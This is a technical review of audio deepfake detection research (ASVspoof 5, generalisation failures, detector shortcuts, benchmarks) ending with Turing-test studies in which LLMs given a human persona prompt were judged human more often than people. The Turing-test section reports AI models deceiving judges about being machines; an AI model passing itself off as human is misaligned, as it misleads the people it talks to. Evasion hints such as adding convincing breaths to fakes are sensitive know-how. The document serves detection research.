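The real speech in ASVspoof 5 consists of audiobooks that volunteers recorded at home or at work. The training set has 400 speakers, the development set 785 and the evaluation set 737, with no speaker in more than one set. The fakes come from 32 attack algorithms, with 8 in the training set, 8 in the development set and 16 in the evaluation set. Several evaluation attacks are variants of attacks in the development set, so the attacks in these two sets are not fully separate.

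Fifty-three teams took part. In the closed condition, they could train only on the organisers' data. In the open condition, they could also use outside recordings and foundation models, which are large networks that other researchers have trained on huge amounts of speech, mostly without labels. The outside data could not include any speaker or recording from the evaluation set. This ruled out some popular models, because their training data came from the same audiobook website as the evaluation set.

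Both conditions used the same evaluation recordings, so comparing them is one of the few fair comparisons in the series. The median EER of the teams' entries was 23.9% in the closed condition and 6.7% in the open one. Team T27 had an EER of 26.2% in the closed condition and 3.4% in the open one. Team T47 had an EER of 9.18% in both, apparently with the same detector and without a foundation model. That score placed it second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

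The top entries also combined several detectors. T45, the winner of the open condition, took a weighted average of six. The best entry listed as a single detector had an EER of 5.56%. A bank that runs only one detector on each call should probably expect an EER closer to 5.56% than to T45's, even on recordings like the challenge's.

Results on the development set overstated how well detectors would do on the evaluation set, although the attacks in both sets were absent from the training data. The EER of Rohdin and colleagues' closed-condition detector rose from 12.2% on the development set to 23.3% on the evaluation set, and that of their open-condition detector rose from 3.0% to 9.3%. Only the evaluation set included compressed recordings, which may account for part of the increase.

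### Old attacks and new ones

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that cuts recordings of the target speaker into small pieces and joins them into new sentences. The easiest were two modern voice-cloning systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a neural system that can clone a voice from a short sample.

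MaryTTS had also been one of the new attacks in 2015, and some otherwise good detectors did noticeably worse on it. Sahidullah and colleagues describe a later detector that reduced the EER for this attack to 0.26% on the 2015 recordings. Detectors in the closed condition nine years later did not do as well against MaryTTS, probably because all eight training attacks were neural systems.

The table shows how two baseline detectors from the closed condition did on five of the attacks. The last column shows results from Wang and colleagues' paper on the recordings, in which they also tried to separate real from fake speech with a program that predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality. An EER near 50% in that column means the program gave the fakes about the same quality ratings as real speech.

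| Attack | RawNet2 EER | AASIST EER | EER from predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaryTTS (joined pieces of recordings) | 63.8% | 60.0% | 13.1% |
| YourTTS (neural cloning) | 39.4% | 32.1% | 56.0% |
| DiffVC (neural voice conversion) | 29.8% | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| ZMM-TTS (neural cloning) | 22.6% | 16.4% | 43.1% |
| XTTS (neural cloning) | 17.5% | 8.9% | 49.6% |

Both detectors did worse than guessing on MaryTTS, although Wang and colleagues could hear where the pieces of speech joined. The predicted quality of XTTS matched that of real speech, but AASIST separated its fakes from real speech better than those of any other attack in the table. How good a fake sounds to people is therefore not a reliable guide to how hard it is to detect. However, the quality ratings are only predictions, because the organisers couldn't afford a listening test.

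Despite its poor sound quality, MaryTTS also fooled the organisers' speaker recognition system. The system's EER was 5.2% for telling a target speaker from other real people and 49.8% for telling the target from a MaryTTS imitation.

Some of the evaluation attacks had been tuned against detectors, which raised error rates. Tuning one set of fakes increased AASIST's EER from 16% to 50%. The effect was much smaller in the open condition, although the tuned attacks were still harder to detect than most others.

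No entry was best on everything. Wang and colleagues note that the ranking of the top three closed entries changed from attack to attack, and suggest that each had adapted to particular families of fakes.

### Neural compression

Of the compression types in the evaluation set, Encodec made detection hardest, followed by narrow-band phone compression. Encodec uses one neural network to reduce speech to a compact code and another to rebuild the sound.

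In the closed condition, the best entry had a minimum detection cost of 0.35 on recordings compressed with Encodec, and the next best had 0.55. In the open condition, the three best entries had costs below 0.2. The median for the better half of the open entries was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with every other type of compression except Encodec combined with MP3.

Some participants questioned what should count as fake. Compressing real speech with Encodec can leave traces that resemble those of a speech synthesiser, because a neural network produces the sound in both cases. The organisers define fakes as the output of text-to-speech or voice conversion, so a real recording still counts as real after compression. This suits a bank, which needs to know whether its customer spoke. However, a detector can no longer rely on signs that a neural network generated the waveform. Wang and colleagues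 expect the definition to need further discussion.

### The best detectors on other collections

After the competition, Wang and colleagues invited the five best open teams to run their detectors, unchanged, on recordings from other collections. All but the winner, T45, accepted. Each test used 3,000 real recordings and 3,000 fakes. The older ASVspoof collections contain studio speech, while the In-the-Wild recordings of public figures come from social media and video sites.

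| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

All four detectors had higher EERs on every other collection. The increases are too large to be due to chance, since an EER of 10% has a margin of error of about one percentage point with this many independent recordings.

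The results on the older rounds are the most surprising. The winner of the 2021 logical access task had an EER of 1.32%, but these newer detectors, with the help of foundation models, had EERs of 13% to 26% on a sample of the same recordings. On the 2015 fakes, which come from much cruder systems, their EERs were 10% to 12%, compared with 1.21% for the winner at the time. (That figure is an average over attacks, so the comparison is approximate.)

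How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector. The 2015 and 2021 winners had trained on studio speech like that in the test, whereas the newer teams had built their detectors for home-recorded audiobooks. An older generator may be enough to fool a modern detector, and developers can't assume that a detector that catches new fakes will also catch old ones. It's unclear from the test whether the unfamiliar fakes or the unfamiliar real recordings caused more of the errors, since both changed at once.

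The 2021 deepfake task is an exception to this pattern. The winner's EER was 15.64%, and all four newer detectors did better on the sample. In that task, the 2021 teams also faced many attacks and recordings unlike their training data. The newer detectors seem to have handled unfamiliar material better than the older ones, but done worse on the material the older ones were built for.

A team's rank on ASVspoof 5 also predicted its rank on other datasets poorly. T43 had the highest EER of the four teams on ASVspoof 5 and on both logical access collections, but by far the lowest on In-the-Wild. T27 had the lowest EER on ASVspoof 5, but its EER on In-the-Wild was almost twice T43's.

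### Training on several rounds

One remedy is to train on more than one collection. Wang and colleagues built another detector on wav2vec 2.0, a foundation model for speech, and trained it on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets. They tested each version on 14 collections. The table gives the EERs for five of the seven combinations. The ADD collections come from a different series of competitions.

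| Test recordings | 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.4% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 8.9% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 4.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
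| FakeOrReal | 11.9% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Codecfake | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | 33.9% | 24.1% | 25.2% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| ADD 2022, track 3.2 | 13.5% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| ADD 2023, round 1 | 25.3% | 14.4% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| ADD 2023, round 2 | 25.5% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| DFADD | 15.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| LibriSeVoc | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
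| SONAR | 33.0% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 25.6% |
| Average | 17.0% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 11.7% |

Adding training data lowered the EER on some collections and raised it on others. Adding the 2015 recordings to those from ASVspoof 5 lowered the EER on SONAR from 25.6% to 15.5% but raised it on Codecfake from 21.7% to 25.9%. Adding the 2019 recordings instead raised the EER on DFADD from 1.5% to 7.3%. Training on all three sets gave the same average EER as training on ASVspoof 5 alone. No combination brought the EER below 21% on Codecfake or 24% on the first ADD collection.

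ASVspoof 5 was the most useful single training set. Training only on the 2015 data gave an average EER of 20.3%, and adding the 2019 data lowered this to 17.1%. ASVspoof 5 has more recordings and far more speakers than the earlier sets, so it is unclear whether quantity or variety made the difference. Small differences between the columns may be due to chance, since retraining the same detector can give a somewhat different result.

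The first column allows a rare comparison over time, because the 2021 teams had to train on the same 2019 recordings. On the deepfake task, the 2021 winner's EER was 15.64% and this detector's was 4.6%. This detector's foundation model, which the 2021 rules did not allow, probably accounts for much of the improvement. But on logical access, the 2021 winner had a much lower EER, 1.32% against 8.9%.

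The version trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 10.6% on that round's recordings, about three times as high as those of the four top entries in the competition's open condition. But it had a lower EER than all four on In-the-Wild, ASVspoof 2019 and both 2021 collections. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 2.5%, while theirs ranged from 6.9% to 14.7%. The test samples may differ and the detectors may have started from different foundation models, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, someone who used the ASVspoof 5 ranking to choose among the five for recordings of public figures would have rejected the one with the lowest EER on In-the-Wild.

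## Why detectors fail on unfamiliar speech

Developers train a detector by giving it recordings labelled real or fake and adjusting it until its scores match the labels. The detector may learn to use signs of speech synthesis, but it can equally use any other difference between the two groups, including accidental ones introduced when researchers assembled the collection. That difference may be absent or even reversed in other recordings. Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries had equal error rates (EERs) of 3% to 4% in the competition and up to 27% on older collections, where the fakes, speakers and recording conditions all differed. Other experiments come closer to changing one of these factors at a time.

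### Silence as a shortcut

In ASVspoof 2019, real recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than the fakes. Developers usually trim the silence from the speech they train TTS systems on, so the generated speech starts immediately. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network using only the length of the silence before the first word of each recording. It had an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set.

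They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself. In some versions they trimmed the silence from both ends of every recording, and in some they used only a random 2.4-second piece, which often leaves out the beginning and end.

| Network | Whole recording | Random piece | Silence trimmed | Trimmed, random piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
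| LSTM | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% | 25.6% |

The higher EERs in the second column probably came mostly from losing the silence. A random piece also contains less audio, but once the silence was gone, using a random piece made little further difference. In another test, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the evaluation set. The LSTM's EER rose from 7% to 35%.

Trimming silence also removes legitimate evidence, because the silence contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may imitate badly. The small network's results prove that the length of the silence alone was informative, but the experiments with larger networks can't show how much those networks relied on its length and how much on its sound.

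### What newer detectors respond to

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence from its evaluation set, but detectors may rely on other shortcuts. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) examined three detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. All three use the same large speech network, WavLM, but turn its output into a score in different ways. Their EERs on ASVspoof 5 were 4% to 5%.

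The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that starts from a representation of average real speech, changes it step by step into the representation of a particular recording, and adds up how much each 20-millisecond frame moves the score. Three researchers inspected the most influential moments in 100 recordings. AASIST seemed to respond mostly to pauses and background noise, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds such as "s", and SLS to word endings and missing frequencies. A natural breath often moved all three detectors' scores towards "real", which a forger could exploit by adding convincing breaths.

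To check these impressions, Staněk and colleagues altered the recordings so that every pause resembled an average pause in real speech. AASIST then missed 99.99% of the fakes at its old threshold, up from 4%. They take this as confirmation that AASIST relies on pauses. However, the change raised the scores of both real and fake recordings, and AASIST's EER rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, so it still ranked real recordings above fakes almost as well as before. This suggests that pauses strongly affect AASIST's scores but add little to its ability to tell real speech from fake.

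The results of smoothing over the loudest speech sounds fit the impressions even less well. The EER of AASIST, which had seemed to rely on pauses, rose to 17.8%, while CA-MHFA's stayed at about 5%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the unnatural edit and that CA-MHFA used the remaining consonants. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results, so it is still uncertain what these detectors respond to.

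### Narrow real speech

A detector can also fail because it has learned to recognize too narrow a range of real speech. Most tests can't reveal this, because they pair many generators with one kind of real recording. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok and colleagues tested three detectors on nine kinds of real speech and 164 generators. They calculated a separate EER for each of the 1,476 pairs, a procedure they call bona fide cross-testing. The table shows EERs for two of the detectors, averaged over all the generators.

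| Real speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer | Wav2Vec-SCL |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences (VCTK) | 1% | 1% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5% | 3% |
| Emotional speech | 7% | 4% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 8% | 10% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11% | 7% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11% | 14% |
| Social media (In-the-Wild) | 12% | 8% |
| Interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 20% | 12% |
| Interviews (AV-Deepfake1M) | 22% | 12% |

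The fakes are the same in every row, so only the real speech can explain the differences. Both detectors did best on VCTK, which also supplied the real speech in their ASVspoof 2019 training data. The interviews differ from VCTK in noise, equipment and speaking style, and the test can't separate the effects of these.

Kwok and colleagues also report the EER for the generator that was hardest to detect, since an attacker can choose which one to use. This EER was at least 31% for every detector and every kind of real speech, including VCTK. An attacker would have to find that generator first, perhaps by trying several on a similar detector.

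The usual alternative is to pool all the fakes and calculate one EER. At any threshold, the pooled missed-fake rate is

missed-fake rate = Σ (generator's share of the fakes) × (missed-fake rate for that generator)

In a pooled EER, a generator with ten times as many clips has ten times as much influence. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2% on generator A and 31% on generator B, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. The pooled EER would be 7% if A made 90% of the fakes, 21% if each made half, and 29% if B made 90%. In the first case, the detector would miss 68% of B's fakes at the pooled threshold, despite the pooled EER of 7%.

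Even an average that counts every generator equally depends on which ones the researchers include. In the cross-test, 110 of the 164 generators came from the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task.

### Are new fakes harder, or only different?

A detector could fail on a new generator because the fakes contain fewer flaws, or because they contain different flaws from those in its training data. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated the two by training a second detector of the same design on the new collection. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. The rise in EER from the old collection to the new one is then

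E(old→new) − E(old→old) = [E(new→new) − E(old→old)] + [E(old→new) − E(new→new)]

The first bracket is the "hardness" gap, which is how much worse a detector does on the new collection even after training on it. The second is the "difference" gap, which training on the new collection removes. If an old detector's EER rises from 5% to 35% on the new collection, and a detector trained on that collection has an EER of 6% on it, hardness accounts for 1 of the 30 percentage points and difference for 29.

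The old collection was ASVspoof 2019, with the silence trimmed. The table shows the results for two of the four designs, in percentage points.

| New test recordings | RawNet2: rise | Harder | Different | wav2vec 2.0: rise | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, cut to 0.25 seconds | 33.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 15.3 | −0.6 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
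| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 18.1 | −2.2 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The first row checks the method on quarter-second clips, which contain less evidence than longer ones. As expected, the method attributes most of RawNet2's performance loss to hardness. On In-the-Wild, it attributes the entire loss to difference. After training on In-the-Wild, that collection was even easier for RawNet2 than ASVspoof 2019.

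Müller and colleagues conclude that larger detectors alone may not solve the problem. Their results show that the new collections contained enough information to separate real recordings from fakes. But they trained detectors on 80% of each collection and tested them on the other 20%, apparently with the same generators in both parts. The In-the-Wild fakes came from only 219 video and audio files, so clips from one file could easily have ended up in both parts. A detector could then have done well by recognising the file. Any such shortcut would make the new collection look easier than it is, so some of the lost performance would be counted as "different" instead of "harder". The difference gap also covers everything that changed between the collections, including the real speech.

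Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, varied only the fake speech in the training set. ASVspoof 2019 has six generators for training, A1 to A6, and 13 others for evaluation. When trained on all six, the SLS-XLSR detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.56% on the evaluation set. Without A1 and A4, its EER was 17.8%. Leaving out any other pair of the four text-to-speech (TTS) systems gave an EER between 0.5% and 1.5%, so training on either A1 or A4 was enough to keep the error low.

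Two other detectors also did worst without A1 and A4, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The number of generators in a training set therefore poorly predicts how well a detector will handle new ones. Broad labels such as "diffusion" may not help much either. Zhu and colleagues ran a single detector on 31 collections, and it was right 96% of the time on one collection of diffusion fakes but 42% of the time on another that mixes diffusion with a related method.

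### Phone lines and compression

A phone or internet connection can make a detector fail on speech from a familiar generator by changing the recording, even if the evidence that the speech is fake survives. The equal error rates of the four detector designs in the harder-or-different study rose by 11 to 21 percentage points on the ASVspoof 2021 logical access recordings, which differ from the 2019 recordings mainly in having been sent over phone and internet connections. For three of the designs, nearly all of the rise occurred because the recordings were different from the training data, not because they were harder to classify.

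Compression can also make real speech look fake. Staněk and colleagues found that most of the confident errors in their sample involved heavily compressed recordings. All three detectors gave high fake scores to real speech after strong compression with AMR, a codec for mobile calls, or Opus, which is common in internet calls. When the researchers reduced the contrast between loud and quiet passages in another experiment, the detectors' false alarm rates roughly doubled, to between 8% and 12%, with thresholds unchanged. Their missed-fake rates stayed about the same or fell slightly.

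### When real speech passes through a neural network

Ordinary processing of real speech can leave traces like a speech synthesiser's. Examples include neural codecs such as Encodec and the neural networks that video-call programs may use to remove noise. In both cases, a person spoke the words, but a computer generated the waveform that the listener hears.

WaveFake and CVoiceFake are collections made by turning real speech into a spectrogram and rebuilding it with a vocoder. Zhu and colleagues count such speech as real, because a vocoder on its own changes neither the words nor the manner of speaking. By that standard, their detector was right on only 2% of the clips in WaveFake and 10% of those in CVoiceFake. Other researchers, including Warren and colleagues in their comparison of listeners with detectors, treat WaveFake clips as fake. By their standard, most of the detector's answers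 on WaveFake would be correct, so the definition of fake speech can determine whether a result is among a detector's worst or its best.

Different users need different definitions of real speech. The ASVspoof organisers count compressed speech as real, which suits a bank, but an archivist who wants an untouched recording may want to know about any neural processing. A recording of the right person saying the right words may still mislead a court if someone has reordered the sentences, and a detector of synthetic waveforms could miss that change.

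Training data also shapes what a detector counts as fake. Rebuilt speech is an easy source of training fakes because researchers can make it from any real recording. Wav2Vec-SCL, the detector with the lowest overall EERs in the cross-test, was trained on rebuilt speech as well as ASVspoof 2019. But Zhu and colleagues argue that this kind of training will cause more false alarms on real speech that has passed through enhancement software. If neural codecs become common on phone networks, a detector that treats their traces as proof that speech is fake could flag nearly every call.

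### Found recordings

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) introduced In-the-Wild, a collection for testing detectors outside the laboratory. It has about 21 hours of real speech and 17 hours of fakes of 58 politicians and other celebrities, all from public sources. The researchers trained twelve detector designs on ASVspoof 2019. RawGAT-ST, the best on that collection, had an EER of 1.2% there and 37% on In-the-Wild. Across all twelve designs, EERs on In-the-Wild ranged from 34% to 91%.

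An EER of 91% is worse than guessing, and it arises when a detector tends to score fakes as more likely to be real than the real recordings. Suppose a detector has learned to treat clean sound as a sign of real speech because its training recordings came from a studio. On clean fakes and noisy real interviews, it will rank most recordings the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would lower the EER from 91% to 9%, so the scores separate the two groups well, but in the wrong direction. Reversal wouldn't help a detector with an EER of 50%, because its scores are no better than guessing. Nobody can know that a detector's scores need reversing without labelled recordings of the new kind.

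The 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest. A newer detector that Wang and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 2.5% on In-the-Wild.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 repeated the exercise with more recent material. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 56.5 hours of audio that people posted on social media or submitted for checking in 2024, and that the whole collection, including video and images, covers 52 languages. The area under the curve (AUC) of leading public audio detectors fell by about 50% compared with earlier benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a detector whose score fell by half from nearly perfect would barely be able to tell real from fake.

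### VoxENES 2026

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight public detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish fakes from ten generators, eight of them from 2025. The real speech comes from audiobooks and VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. The last column shows EERs for fakes with loud white noise added.

| Detector | Training data | All fakes | Unprocessed fakes | Noisy fakes |
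|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | ASVspoof 5 | 29.0% | 26.7% | 17.4% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 39.2% | 41.0% | 32.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Real speech only | 43.2% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Mixed fakes | 44.4% | 39.9% | 61.2% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2021 | 47.0% | 51.3% | 27.9% |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 51.5% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| Wav2Vec2-DF | Mixed fakes | 55.5% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
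| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 57.9% | 54.4% | 67.5% |

Of the eight detectors tested, the best had an overall equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%, and three did worse than guessing. ECAPA-TDNN, one of the eight, is a speaker recognition network that the researchers adapted for detection by measuring how far each recording was from an average of real speech.

Adding noise surprisingly made fakes easier to detect, cutting AST's EER from 26.7% to 17.4% and nearly halving RawNet2's. The likely reason is that Sharma and Wang seem to have added noise only to the fakes. They made ten processed versions of each fake, with changes such as noise, compression or a different speed. Their dataset tables list 4,600 original fakes, 46,000 processed fakes and 3,028 real recordings, but no processed real recordings. Their description of the processing also mentions only fakes, although a later sentence discusses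 the effect of noise on real speech as if they had added it to both.

In the noise test, only the synthetic clips had white noise added, so a program that could recognise only white noise would have been nearly perfect. Four detectors improved, perhaps because they treat noise as a sign of fakery, and three got worse, perhaps because they treat it as a sign of a real recording. The results show that noise affects the detectors' scores, but can't show whether it makes synthetic speech easier or harder to recognise. Processing the real recordings in the same ways would fix this.

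Ten of every eleven fakes are processed clips, so the overall figures mostly reflect this flawed comparison. The detectors did hardly better on the unprocessed fakes, which give a fairer comparison. AST's EER was 26.7%, and the others' ranged from 40% to 54%. On Seed-VC, a voice conversion system from 2025, every detector had an EER of at least 41%.

Sharma and Wang made every clip four seconds long by cutting longer ones and padding shorter ones with silence. They expect this to be harmless because they treated real and fake clips alike, but if fakes were more often shorter than four seconds, the padding would still help reveal them. The pooled equal error rate (EER) gives extra weight to the two oldest generators, voice conversion systems from 2023 and 2024, because they produced 43% of the unprocessed fakes.

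### Commercial detectors on the Podonos benchmark

Commercial detectors have done far better on recent fakes. Podonos, a company that evaluates speech systems, began comparing detectors in May 2026 with its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. The test has 4,524 short English clips in six file formats, half real and half from recent generators. Each detector answers "real" or "fake" at its own default threshold, and Podonos keeps the correct answers private. The table shows some of the 16 detectors in the June release, *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

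| Detector | Type | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Missed-fake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | Commercial | 98.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | Commercial | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | Commercial | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 (ASVspoof 2019) | Public | 62.9% | 13.4% | 60.8% |
| AST (ASVspoof 5) | Public | 56.8% | 69.0% | 17.4% |
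| RawNet2 (ASVspoof 2019) | Public | 50.7% | 35.9% | 62.7% |
| AASIST3 (ASVspoof 5) | Public | 47.6% | 6.3% | 98.4% |

All nine public detectors scored between 48% and 63%. By October, the benchmark had 28 systems, 13 of which scored above 95%. Neural Defend scored highest, at 99.93%.

The gap between commercial and public detectors is real, but part of it comes from where thresholds are set. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October table, in which a public detector called NII AntiDeepfake was 70% accurate. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of real clips but missed 59% of the fakes. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.4, so if its scores roughly follow bell curves, a better threshold might have raised its accuracy to almost 90%. Another detector with freely downloadable weights, pellav2, reached 96% without a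 threshold adjustment.

The benchmark may also overstate how well the commercial systems perform. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for Neural Defend, its real speech comes from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS. These are public collections of people reading aloud, which many developers use for training, so the test contains little unfamiliar real speech. The test audio is also public, and most vendors run their own software on it and send in the answers. A vendor could therefore identify the real clips by matching them against the public collections, though nobody has shown that a vendor cheated. Under the current rules, vendors also see their score before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may never appear.

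Podonos has also released versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, but no results for them had come out when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote their report. Those results would be more useful to a bank than more precise results on studio speech.

### A limit of detection, or outdated training data?

In May, Podonos blamed the failures of public detectors on the age of ASVspoof 2019, which predates ElevenLabs and other modern cloning systems. Good evidence supports this explanation. Commercial detectors that presumably had newer training data caught nearly all the fakes that the public ones missed. The newer detector reached an EER of 2.5% on In-the-Wild, so better training can largely solve a test that once looked hopeless. *AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on its three million clips cut error rates on other collections by 44% to 52% compared with existing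 methods. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector that beat earlier public systems on a leaderboard of many collections, mainly through varied training data and balanced sampling rather than a complex design.

But newer data doesn't always help. The public detectors in the June table that were trained on ASVspoof 5 did no better than the older ones, and Podonos concluded that newer training data alone doesn't close the gap. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding ASVspoof 5 to a detector's training data improved results on some collections and worsened them on others, including In-the-Wild. In 2022, adding the 13 evaluation generators from ASVspoof 2019 to RawNet2's training data lowered its EER on In-the-Wild only from 33.9% to 33.1%. The real speech in those added recordings also came from VCTK, so the detector was trained on more fakes but no new kind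 of real recording.

Training methods matter as well as data. Singh and colleagues trained on the same ASVspoof 2019 recordings, but held back A1 and A4 until later and penalized the detector for forgetting what it had learned from the others. This cut SLS-XLSR's EER on the Fake-or-Real collection from 42% to 26%. *DeepFense*, a comparison of detector designs, found that the large pre-trained speech network made the most difference and the final classifier made almost none.

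"A limit of detection" could mean that the best fakes no longer differ from real speech, so no detector could catch them. Current results don't support this for the generators in these tests. Detectors trained on the new collections separated fake from real speech well in the harder-or-different study, and several commercial systems made few errors on recent generators. The phrase could also mean that no detector can learn from existing fakes how to recognise those from future generators. These results provide little evidence either way, because the detectors may have trained on data as new as the fakes they caught, or newer. ASVspoof 5, for example, came out two years after In-the-Wild.

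VoxENES comes closer to testing this, since most of its generators are newer than the detectors' training data. But it also changed the real speech and the processing, and it included no commercial detectors. A better test would freeze a detector and its threshold on a fixed date, then score it on generators released after that date. Researchers would also train an updated copy on some clips from each new generator and score both versions on other clips, with different speakers and recording sessions.

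| Frozen detector | Updated detector | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Few errors | Detectors can generalize to new generators |
| Many errors | Few errors | The evidence is there, but training data goes out of date |
| Many errors | Many errors | New fakes are too hard for this design, and perhaps for any |

To tell whether new generators cause a detector to fail, researchers would need the same number of clips from each generator and identical processing for real and fake speech. They should also test the detector, without retraining it, on new real recordings alongside old fakes. If it failed there too, the new generators wouldn't be the only cause, and might not be a cause at all.

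Podonos has so far kept the same clips while vendors submitted newer detectors. It could rerun the public detectors on new clips at any time, because their weights don't change. A commercial detector on a vendor's own servers can change without notice, so the vendor would have to give the tester a copy before the new generators came out.

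## Applying these lessons to other tests of AI deception

Researchers who test whether a chatbot can pass for a person in writing face many of the same measurement problems as those who test fake speech. Researchers who build detectors for language models' lies share many of these problems and also have to decide what counts as a lie.

### Turing tests in text

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people chat with one partner for five minutes and then say whether it was a human or a machine. Participants answered "human" after 54% of chats with GPT-4, 22% of chats with ELIZA (a rule-based program from the 1960s) and 67% of chats with real people. The title fits these results only if you compare the 54% with the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing it with the 67% for real people gives a d′ of 0.34, about three times the figure for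 the Queen Mary voice clones, so participants could tell GPT-4 from people, though not well.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) used a format closer to Turing's own. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, knowing there was one of each, and then chose the one they thought was the person. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), 126 students and 158 online participants took part in five-minute chats, and another 205 people took part in a repeat with fifteen-minute chats. Some models got a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

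The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates, using the formula for choosing between two clips.

| System | Persona prompt | Minutes | Judges chose the machine as the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% | 0.51 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% | 1.14 |
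| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% | −0.32 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% | 1.35 |

GPT-4.5's 73% is strong evidence that it can deceive strangers in a short chat. It is also evidence that judges could tell GPT-4.5 and people apart but mistook which was which. This is the hyperrealism that the Queen Mary researchers looked for in voices and didn't find.

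Judges tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a human, so a machine could win by matching that stereotype better than a real stranger did. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.5 writes more like a person than people do. Its 73% win rate also depends on the people it competed against. Students did slightly better as judges than online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Without the persona prompt, judges correctly picked out GPT-4.5 as the machine 64% of the time, so the 73% describes the model with a particular prompt, not the model alone. The 73% is still the relevant figure for fraud, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt too.

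### Passing by failing to find a difference

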